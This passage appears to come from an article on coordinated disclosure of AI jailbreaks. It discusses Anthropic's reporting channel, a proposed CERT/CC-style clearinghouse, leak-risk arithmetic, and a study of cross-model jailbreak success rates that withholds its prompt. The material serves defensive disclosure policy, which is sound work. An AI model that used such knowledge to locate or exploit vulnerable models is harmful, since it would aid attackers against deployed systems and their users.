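They praise one programme as an exception. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use the channel without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They are also explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other companies. However, the programme doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover other models or other kinds of harm.

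For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify all the affected companies at once and coordinate publication after a fix. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, a centre that has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but developers can still choose not to respond. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement more and publish how much they use it.

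### The case against telling everyone

Each additional recipient of a jailbreak could leak it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that nobody should publish a powerful jailbreak before the affected companies have fixed it, because attackers could use it at once. They therefore want jailbreaks shared widely but privately.

Whether sharing the technique reduces the danger depends on how likely a leak is and how fast the recipients act. In the three-company example, suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers have the technique from the start if the finder tells only the first company. The expected exposure to informed attackers is then 0.1 × 63 = 6.3 model-days. If the finder tells all three companies and they all patch by day 3, the expected exposure is 3 × 3 = 9 model-days multiplied by the chance that attackers have the technique. Sharing is then better unless it raises that chance above 70%.

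If the other two companies need 30 days to patch even when they hear on the first day, the total stays at 63 model-days, and any extra risk of a leak makes early sharing worse than waiting. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. For an open-weight model, even a quick fix protects only new versions, because people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

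Someone who finds a jailbreak can limit the risk by telling only the companies whose models are vulnerable to it. But that requires testing it on each company's product, which usually violates the terms of use, and the legal protections for ordinary security research may not apply.

*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* gives success rates for 23 models but leaves out the jailbreak prompt. The author recognised that even a list of vulnerable models could help an attacker choose a target, but published the rates so that the public and the developers would know about the problem. The author also offers a private report to AI companies and government AI security institutes on request.
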